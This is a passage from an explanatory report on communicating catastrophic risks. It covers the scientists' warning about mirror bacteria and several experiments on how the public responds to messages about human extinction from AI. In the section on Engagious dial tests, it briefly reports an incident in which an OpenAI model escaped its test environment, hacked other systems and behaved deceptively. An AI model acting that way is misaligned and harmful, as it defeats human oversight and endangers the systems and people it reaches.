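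Division also made exaggerations harder to correct. Allen complained that whenever scientists criticised an environmental slogan, people who rejected climate science used their words to dismiss the whole issue. But scientists who stayed silent seemed to endorse the slogan.

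## Mirror life: a warning about a capability at least a decade away

The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 had no measurements like those of climate scientists, because mirror bacteria do not exist. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and some of them had long hoped to do so themselves.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Its parts would fit one another, so in theory it could live and divide like an ordinary bacterium, but they would often not fit the molecules of other organisms.

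Chemists already make single mirror molecules, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), these molecules are not the main worry because, unlike bacteria, they cannot reproduce. A mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory, since evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

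An immune system must detect a bacterium before it can attack it, and it does so largely with receptors that fit the shapes of molecules on the invader. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that the immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape, but then he looked at the steps that come before antibodies. The cells that first detect an invader use handed receptors and may not react to a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins have also resisted being cut into the fragments that help start antibody production.

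Bacteria get into the body all the time through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Most germs have adapted to particular hosts, but the immune defenses of people, other animals and plants could all fail against mirror bacteria.

Outside the body, viruses infect ordinary bacteria and amoebae eat them. Those viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the predators might be unable to digest it. The bacterium would have trouble using much of the food around it, whose molecules are also handed, but some nutrients have no handedness. If it could live on those, it might spread through soil and water like an invasive species and keep infecting the organisms there.

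### How enthusiasts became worried

In 1992, chemists pointed out in *Science* that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, as Smith (2025) reminded a workshop at the US National Academies in *Opening remarks*. Few people took much notice at the time, because nobody was close to making it.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation then gave a team a grant to work towards mirror cells, worth $4 million according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) and $3 million according to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov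 Press). Public funders in China and Europe supported similar work.

The same year, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying for research on biological risks by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt came to suspect that an escaped mirror bacterium might be unstoppable. Over dinner in February 2022 he explained the idea to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman described it to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, and none of them could find a mistake.

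Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group of experts tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. One was Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and was embarrassed not to have seen the danger first. Glass told Ornes he had begun to feel ill as he realised that his twenty years of work might help cause a catastrophe.

### The warning

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Two of the 38 authors had won Nobel prizes and 16 belonged to national academies. They worked in nine countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States. Most had been sceptical when they started.

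They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but gave no probability. They described the ability to create mirror life as "likely at least a decade away", and two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Both are estimates of when someone could make the organism if they tried, and the authors hoped that nobody would.

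Adamala and colleagues mainly asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse to pay for attempts, and governments to consider laws against such attempts and limits on a few of the steps toward them. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue.

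They did not think safe laboratories or deliberately weakened bacteria would be enough, although both had helped settle the dispute over recombinant DNA. Laboratories have accidents, and once someone had published a way to make a weakened mirror bacterium, others could make one without the weakness. George Church, one of the 38, thought scientists in the 1970s had ignored deliberate misuse. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and field.

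### What institutions did

Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. In February 2025, at a conference held fifty years after the original Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester also held meetings, and the National University of Singapore planned another for autumn 2026.

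International bodies have warned strongly about mirror life, but none of them can stop a laboratory from working on it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief quoted by the United Nations University, called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* discussed mirror life in its latest Doomsday Clock statement.

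Funders can block this research, at least by scientists who depend on them. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar policy in November 2025. Britain's main public funder, UKRI, did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Two of the warning's authors wrote in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

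National governments have done little. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on a January 2025 expert discussion, mainly urges regulators to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments still had no stated policy. A working group with chairs from several continents is drafting a policy for them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

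These responses are less independent than a list of them suggests, and institutions that heard the case from the same people should not be counted as separate confirmations of it. Some of the scientists behind the warning helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit led by James Smith, one of the 38. Its backers include the Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, and it provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel that discussed who funds the warnings as well as the science. The funding does not make the biology wrong, and Relman and Hand changed their minds after checking it against their own fields.

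### The objections

Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin, who develops synthetic organisms, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that the bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". He was also unconvinced that it made sense to raise an alarm so far in advance. He placed the threat at "about position 382 on my list" of things that might harm the human race, though he thought it worth more study.

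Others think the warning underestimated the body's defences. Perrin, a critic cited by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs already available. Those drugs seem unlikely to help much. Most antibiotics work by fitting bacterial molecules of a particular handedness, and computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggested that few would work on mirror bacteria.

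The objection about immunity is stronger. Glycans, the sugar chains on the surfaces of cells, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in germs, and immune systems recognise both. Fady considers immune evasion the next big thing to check, and says it shouldn't be hard for anyone with a laboratory and some money. Researchers could expose immune cells to mirror molecules without making anything that can reproduce. If the cells reacted strongly, one of the main reasons to expect a worldwide catastrophe would no longer hold. A weak reaction would strengthen the case for concern, although experiments on separate molecules can't show how a whole organism would fare in a lung or a lake.

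Esvelt replies to the doubters that no benefit could justify even a small chance of losing everything. This argument is persuasive about mirror bacteria themselves because they offer so little. Their main suggested use is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways.

The argument is harder to apply to research that stops short of a living cell. Adamala would stop short of making mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, because she thinks a mirror organism would be fairly close once they existed. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and a broad moratorium on early research premature. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but said he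 could accept them if nobody put one in a cell. Hardly anyone now defends building mirror bacteria, so the dispute is more about how far short of them scientists should stop.

### The press and the public

Newspapers and magazines covered the warning widely. Axios' headline, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024), was fairly close to what the scientists had asked for, and the story said that the ability was probably at least a decade away. Later headlines were more dramatic. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* and Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) put the worst case in the title and left out the date. Cara (2026) more cautiously used a question, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* The twelve-year climate slogan lost its qualifications in a similar way. But "at least a decade" is the earliest date for a capability, so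 it would be hard to turn into a countdown.

No one appears to have surveyed the public about mirror life. GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, reported at one event that public concern had grown significantly since 2024, but gave no figures. One of its directors introduced mirror biology there as a possible existential threat "you have never heard of". Parker and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, thought awareness was still limited outside specialist circles. Deltapoll conducted the nearest poll, for the UK Government's *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* (2024). It questioned 3,000 British adults about engineering biology in general, four months before the warning about mirror life. Almost all the evidence on how people responded to the warning is therefore about experts and institutions.

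Parker and colleagues want governments to start explaining mirror life and to choose their analogies carefully. One French researcher told Noema that mirror life was "a kind of space invader". The comparison makes the failure of natural defences easy to understand, but it could also suggest that mirror life is already on its way, when the main point of the warning is that people can decide not to make it.

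### What the extra time allowed

Nearly three years passed between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and the article in *Science*. Paul Berg's committee on recombinant DNA took only three months to produce its letter, because other laboratories could already do the experiments. The mirror-life group had time to bring in specialists who might prove it wrong, write up the evidence at length, and brief officials before they read about the danger in the news. None of this would have been sensible if a laboratory had been a year away from making mirror life.

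Few people seem to have had money at stake in mirror life. Public agencies funded the early research, and WHO sees little use for mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. By contrast, Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech within two years of signing Berg's letter. Governments also have less reason to race than they did over the bomb, because a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that released it as much as any enemy. The scientists who issued the warning worry more about an extremist group that wanted to do as much harm as possible.

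The main request was therefore easy to accept. Nobody can build mirror life yet, so a scientist who promises not to build it gives up a distant ambition and perhaps a grant. Support for the promise is real, but it is weak evidence of what researchers would do if keeping it required a greater sacrifice. The argument over ribosomes is an early indication, since Zhu and others object to the restrictions that would affect work they are doing or hope to do.

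Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, called the early consensus a rare chance to prevent a global threat from emerging. But Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults feel it is too early to act. They may not notice when that changes, because scientists with no interest in mirror life could bring it closer, as the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned at the end of 2025, according to BBC Science Focus. Zakaria wants people to decide now which advances should prompt intervention and who should watch for them.

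## Experiments on messages about human extinction from AI

For years before 2023, some researchers warned the public that AI could cause human extinction. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how it might happen in a widely read book, *Superintelligence*. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and its rivals hurried to catch up. Extinction-risk messages, which say that a technology could kill all or nearly all people, reached a much larger audience the following spring.

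Several teams have since tested such messages. People who read about extinction became more likely to believe that AI could cause it. But when people compared several messages about AI, they said the ones about extinction would do the least to make them act.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The institute asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

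The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation, but it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, so people could sign it for different reasons. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of the earliest signatories, puts the total number of signatories at 50,000 and describes a wide range of motives. Even some of the experts whom the institute had approached personally did not agree with every line.

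That May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. The statement gave no date and recommended no particular action, so executives could sign it without promising the kind of halt that the March letter had called for at their companies.

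No leading company paused, but *Big bang, low bar* notes that officials discussed extinction in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held an AI safety summit in November 2023.

In July 2023 YouGov put the statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70 percent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40 percent agreed. The same study surveyed 89 people before and after they attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Agreement rose only from 93 to 96 percent, but strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical of the public, and agreeing with the statement commits no one to act. None of these figures measures how much people care about the issue compared with rents or hospitals.

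### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Critics soon complained that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw such talk as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy.

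*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also thought that current problems deserved full attention. His opposition to talk of extinction complicates the suspicion that such talk simply serves the companies.

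*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection that talk of extinction leads people to neglect the harm AI does today. According to this objection, such talk attracts hype and investment to AI, and it lets technology executives dominate the debate while they recommend regulating themselves. Companies could then steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians would write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

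Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the first link. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. They also pointed out that many academics and campaigners with no stake in the companies had signed the extinction statement. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. Readers can check the reasoning for themselves, but a lack of evidence for the critics' claims doesn't prove them wrong.

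### Testing the objection on 10,800 people

Earlier experiments mentioned extinction only briefly. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI was dangerous and "could spell the end of humanity". The sentence did not significantly reduce their support for AI, but the experiment took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

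Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

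Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that people would respond to the subject and not to differences in the writing.

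In the first study, people rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up a harm's likelihood with its severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance. The last column shows which results remained significant after a correction for this.

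| What people rated | Study and scale | Difference from control | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
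| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

Reading five headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The increase was modest but appeared in two separate samples. The control group read nothing, so alarming news about AI on any subject might have produced part of the increase.

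Only one result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The third study, which was larger, found no such drop. Its figures imply a 95 percent interval for the change of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a drop that large. On this evidence, reading about extinction reduces people's worry about bias or lost jobs only slightly, if at all.

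People in the third study still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, and thought immediate harm more likely. Oddly, they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show that human extinction is worse than widespread misinformation, or perhaps respondents did not really picture everyone dying.

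Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about, whereas the critics were mostly complaining about institutions. A survey respondent can rate both misinformation and extinction nine out of ten for concern. But newspapers have limited front-page space, legislators have limited time, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on research into both runaway AI and biased hiring software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

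Researchers could test the institutional version by counting news stories, grants and bills before and after the spring of 2023. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without the letter and the statement, which would be hard because ChatGPT was changing what people wrote about AI in the same months.

### Asking people which message would move them

Campaigners worry instead that warnings of extinction alarm people without getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

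The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. It showed each person four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which was the least. Each person did this 15 times, and so saw each message three or four times on average. A message scored well if people often chose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. People tend to score everything highly when they rate things one at a time, and this method prevents that by making them choose.

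Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk ranked last or second last in most groups of the population, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

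Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored low mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. Differently worded messages about extinction might also have done better, but the theme ranked low in so many groups that bad wording is probably not the whole explanation.

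The method also only ranks the six themes, and the ranking could be the same whether all of them or none of them would make people more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to protest.

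The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risks; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously and hope that people who are angry about nearer harms will demand rules that also reduce it, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. Other researchers should repeat the test, because these four were looking for a message that campaigners could use. But they want the public to worry about extinction, so they had little reason to hope that the extinction message would come last.

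Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. The first explanation is doubtful as a general rule, because the pooled studies of fear appeals found no condition in which frightening messages reliably backfired. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, although studies at the time found only a brief rise in the salience of nuclear war.

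In Trippenbach and colleagues' data, Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in May 2023, but hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after confiding in a chatbot. They accept that searches are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political interest.

A British trial reached a similar result about extinction. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. According to the LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted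 action.

Job losses did less well in Britain than in the American test, where environmental harm was not an option. The order depends on the country and the other options, but extinction came last in both tests. Social Change Lab also works with campaigners. In its funding request on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, it promised evidence that AI campaigners could use immediately and offered advice to at least two advocacy organisations.

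The same post also cites real campaigns as evidence for the finding. PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

### From saying to signing

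An experiment on AI and jobs shows how far people's stated intentions can mislead. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The aim was to find out why politicians said so little about AI when so many voters seemed to want action. In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

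Everyone outside the control group read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. The table shows how much each version changed people's answers, in percentage points.

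| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to a warning, raised demand for government action without making people more willing to ask for it. It did not significantly reduce willingness to sign, so the conclusion applies only to the other two statements. The politician was also invented and had no party, and voters might react very differently to the same words from someone they already supported or detested.

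The statements moved people towards the middle, because optimistic ones mostly reassured pessimists and pessimistic ones mostly worried optimists. Battiston and colleagues think this is one reason parties have avoided the subject, since a party that wants to stand out gains little from an issue that brings voters' views closer together. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the effect on policy preferences had disappeared.

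Respondents could also choose one of three real Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. Almost 43 percent of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did so after receiving a link to their petition at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows changes only in what people said they would do.

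Just over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, 36 percent to the pessimistic one and 12 percent to the optimistic one. The far higher rate of signing in the British trial suggests that the rate depends heavily on the petition and on how easy it is to sign. If thirteen out of fourteen people who intend to sign never do, a test of intentions could easily rank messages in the wrong order. The few who follow through on a message about extinction might be more committed than the many who like a message about jobs, but nobody seems to have checked.

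### Making a catastrophe believable

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal Americans, in late July and August 2026. Men and women took part in separate groups.

In the first round, the script asked people to worry about a catastrophe because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the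 incident.

Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. This test suggests that a real event can make a warning much more convincing. It also suggests that famous names are a poor substitute for such an event, at least with conservatives, even though the 2023 statement got much of its attention because of who had signed it.

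The comparison between rounds does not isolate the effect of the incident, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. A few focus groups also cannot show how common a reaction is in the population. Testing the finding would require a randomised experiment in which some people read about the incident and others read the same message without it.

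The script that worked started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then described how AI might threaten humanity. It ended with specific remedies, including government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these to "more regulation" in general. In the first round, participants had supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies might therefore not need to mention extinction, though it is hard to see how anyone could argue for halting AI development without mentioning it.

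The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers three survey experiments on ways to explain AI, run with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. People in each experiment read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. The messages were about bias, for instance comparing AI to an amplifier that makes society's prejudices louder, so the experiments cannot show how people respond to warnings of extinction.

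FrameWorks Institute tested definitions of AI in a more relevant pilot survey of 250 people, some of whom initially described AI as a sentient, independent being. The two definitions that best corrected this both described AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that it has no awareness or consciousness. Such a definition helps people see how a hiring program could copy old prejudices, but it may make extinction from AI harder to imagine, because a listener could conclude that something without a mind cannot pursue a goal. People who worry about extinction generally think a system could be dangerous without being conscious, and they would also have to explain that.

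### How a message can worry people and still come last

The experiments on extinction messages measured different things, so their results can all be right. Suppose reading about extinction makes an extra 4 people in 100 willing to sign a petition, and reading about jobs makes an extra 10. An experiment with a control group would find that the extinction message works, but a test in which people chose between the two would rank it below the jobs message.

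Hoes and Gilardi asked people what AI could do, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make them act. Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still see nothing to do about it, as many Americans did with the atomic bomb in 1946. A parent who worries about a chatbot can take away a phone or complain to a school, and opponents of a data centre can go to a planning meeting. People who worry about extinction have no such obvious step to take, and the threat is to everyone rather than to particular people. They may also be less angry about it if nobody seems to have done anything wrong yet.

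Social Change Lab's work also hints that what makes people fear AI may differ from what makes them act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest, mentions the group's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, while environmental harm was the most likely to make them act.

Under Witte's model of fear appeals, a frightening message about AI would also need to convince people that something effective can be done. One experiment with 1,200 Americans compared frightening, hopeful and mixed messages about an AI catastrophe. The frightening message raised people's estimates of the risk most. The hopeful message increased support for regulation most, partly by convincing people that regulation would work. But the frightening message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

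Making the victims more personal does not always make a warning more effective. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases presented as coming from the parent's own future child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

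Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor results of extinction messages partly to the event's distance in time, but they did not vary the date in their messages, as a later experiment did. They also tested members of the public, who may not be the most important audience. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A politician who is convinced that the danger is real has practical next steps that most voters lack, such as tabling an amendment or questioning a minister.

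## An experiment that varied the date: AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether AI worries people more when it is expected sooner. They told randomly chosen Americans that experts expected transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most human jobs, in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The closer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of policies to deal with the losses, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics* (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). People who blame distance for the weak response to extinction-risk messages assume that a closer date would make AI seem more alarming, but the experiment tested this only for job loss, a milder harm.

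### The forecasts and the questions

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year. A control group received no information about timelines.

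For someone reading in March 2024, the three dates were roughly two, six and thirty-six years away. Research on psychological distance suggests that 2026 should have felt much more real than 2060. A forty-year-old teacher, for example, would expect to still be working in 2026 and 2030 but retired by 2060.

Participants then estimated when automation would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including retraining for workers, limits on automation, more money for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

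### What changed and what did not

Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast and found that they were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but had similar policy preferences. People who had read about AI's rapid development also expected automation somewhat sooner, but the shift was too small to matter much.

UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing about the effect of the date itself. Near the top, it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but Menon and Zhang wrote in their abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase such concerns. Further down, the release reports that people whose text led them to expect imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates, and that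 only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

The abstract is more reliable than the claim about anxiety near the top of the release, because the researchers wrote the abstract and the details in the release support it. That claim is probably a garbled account of the combined result. Reading that AI would take jobs worried people a little, but an earlier date did not worry them more.

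The 2060 result is odd and calls for some caution. When three groups are each compared with the control, there is up to a 14 percent chance that at least one will look significantly different on a given question even if no forecast has any effect. Also, a significant result for 2060 and none for 2026 doesn't prove that the 2060 group was more worried than the 2026 group.

### How small an effect the experiment could detect

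A finding of no effect is informative only if the experiment was large enough to notice one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Measure differences between groups in standard deviations. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups, is then √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057.
2. A difference counts as significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This is about 0.11 standard deviations.
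3. If the true difference were exactly 0.11, about half of all such experiments would miss it, because chance would push the result below the threshold. For an 80 percent chance of success, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057, or about 0.16.

The experiment would therefore often have missed an effect smaller than 0.16 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question where half the control group says yes, an effect of that size is a rise from 50 to 58 percent. The experiment would probably have missed a five-point rise, even though a public campaign would count that as a success.

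Combining the three forecast groups gives 1,830 people to compare with 610, which lowers the detectable effect to about 0.13. If every forecast raised worry by 0.10, whatever its date, a single group would show a significant effect about 42 percent of the time, and the combined groups about 57 percent. So the forecasts could all have had the same small effect, even though the combined result was significant and only one of the three separate results was.

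The experiment rules out large effects. For any difference that is not significant, the estimate is below 0.11 and the top of the 95 percent confidence interval is below about 0.22. The average effect of fear appeals in general is higher, at 0.29, though this is only a rough comparison for a change of date.

### Earlier warnings about automation

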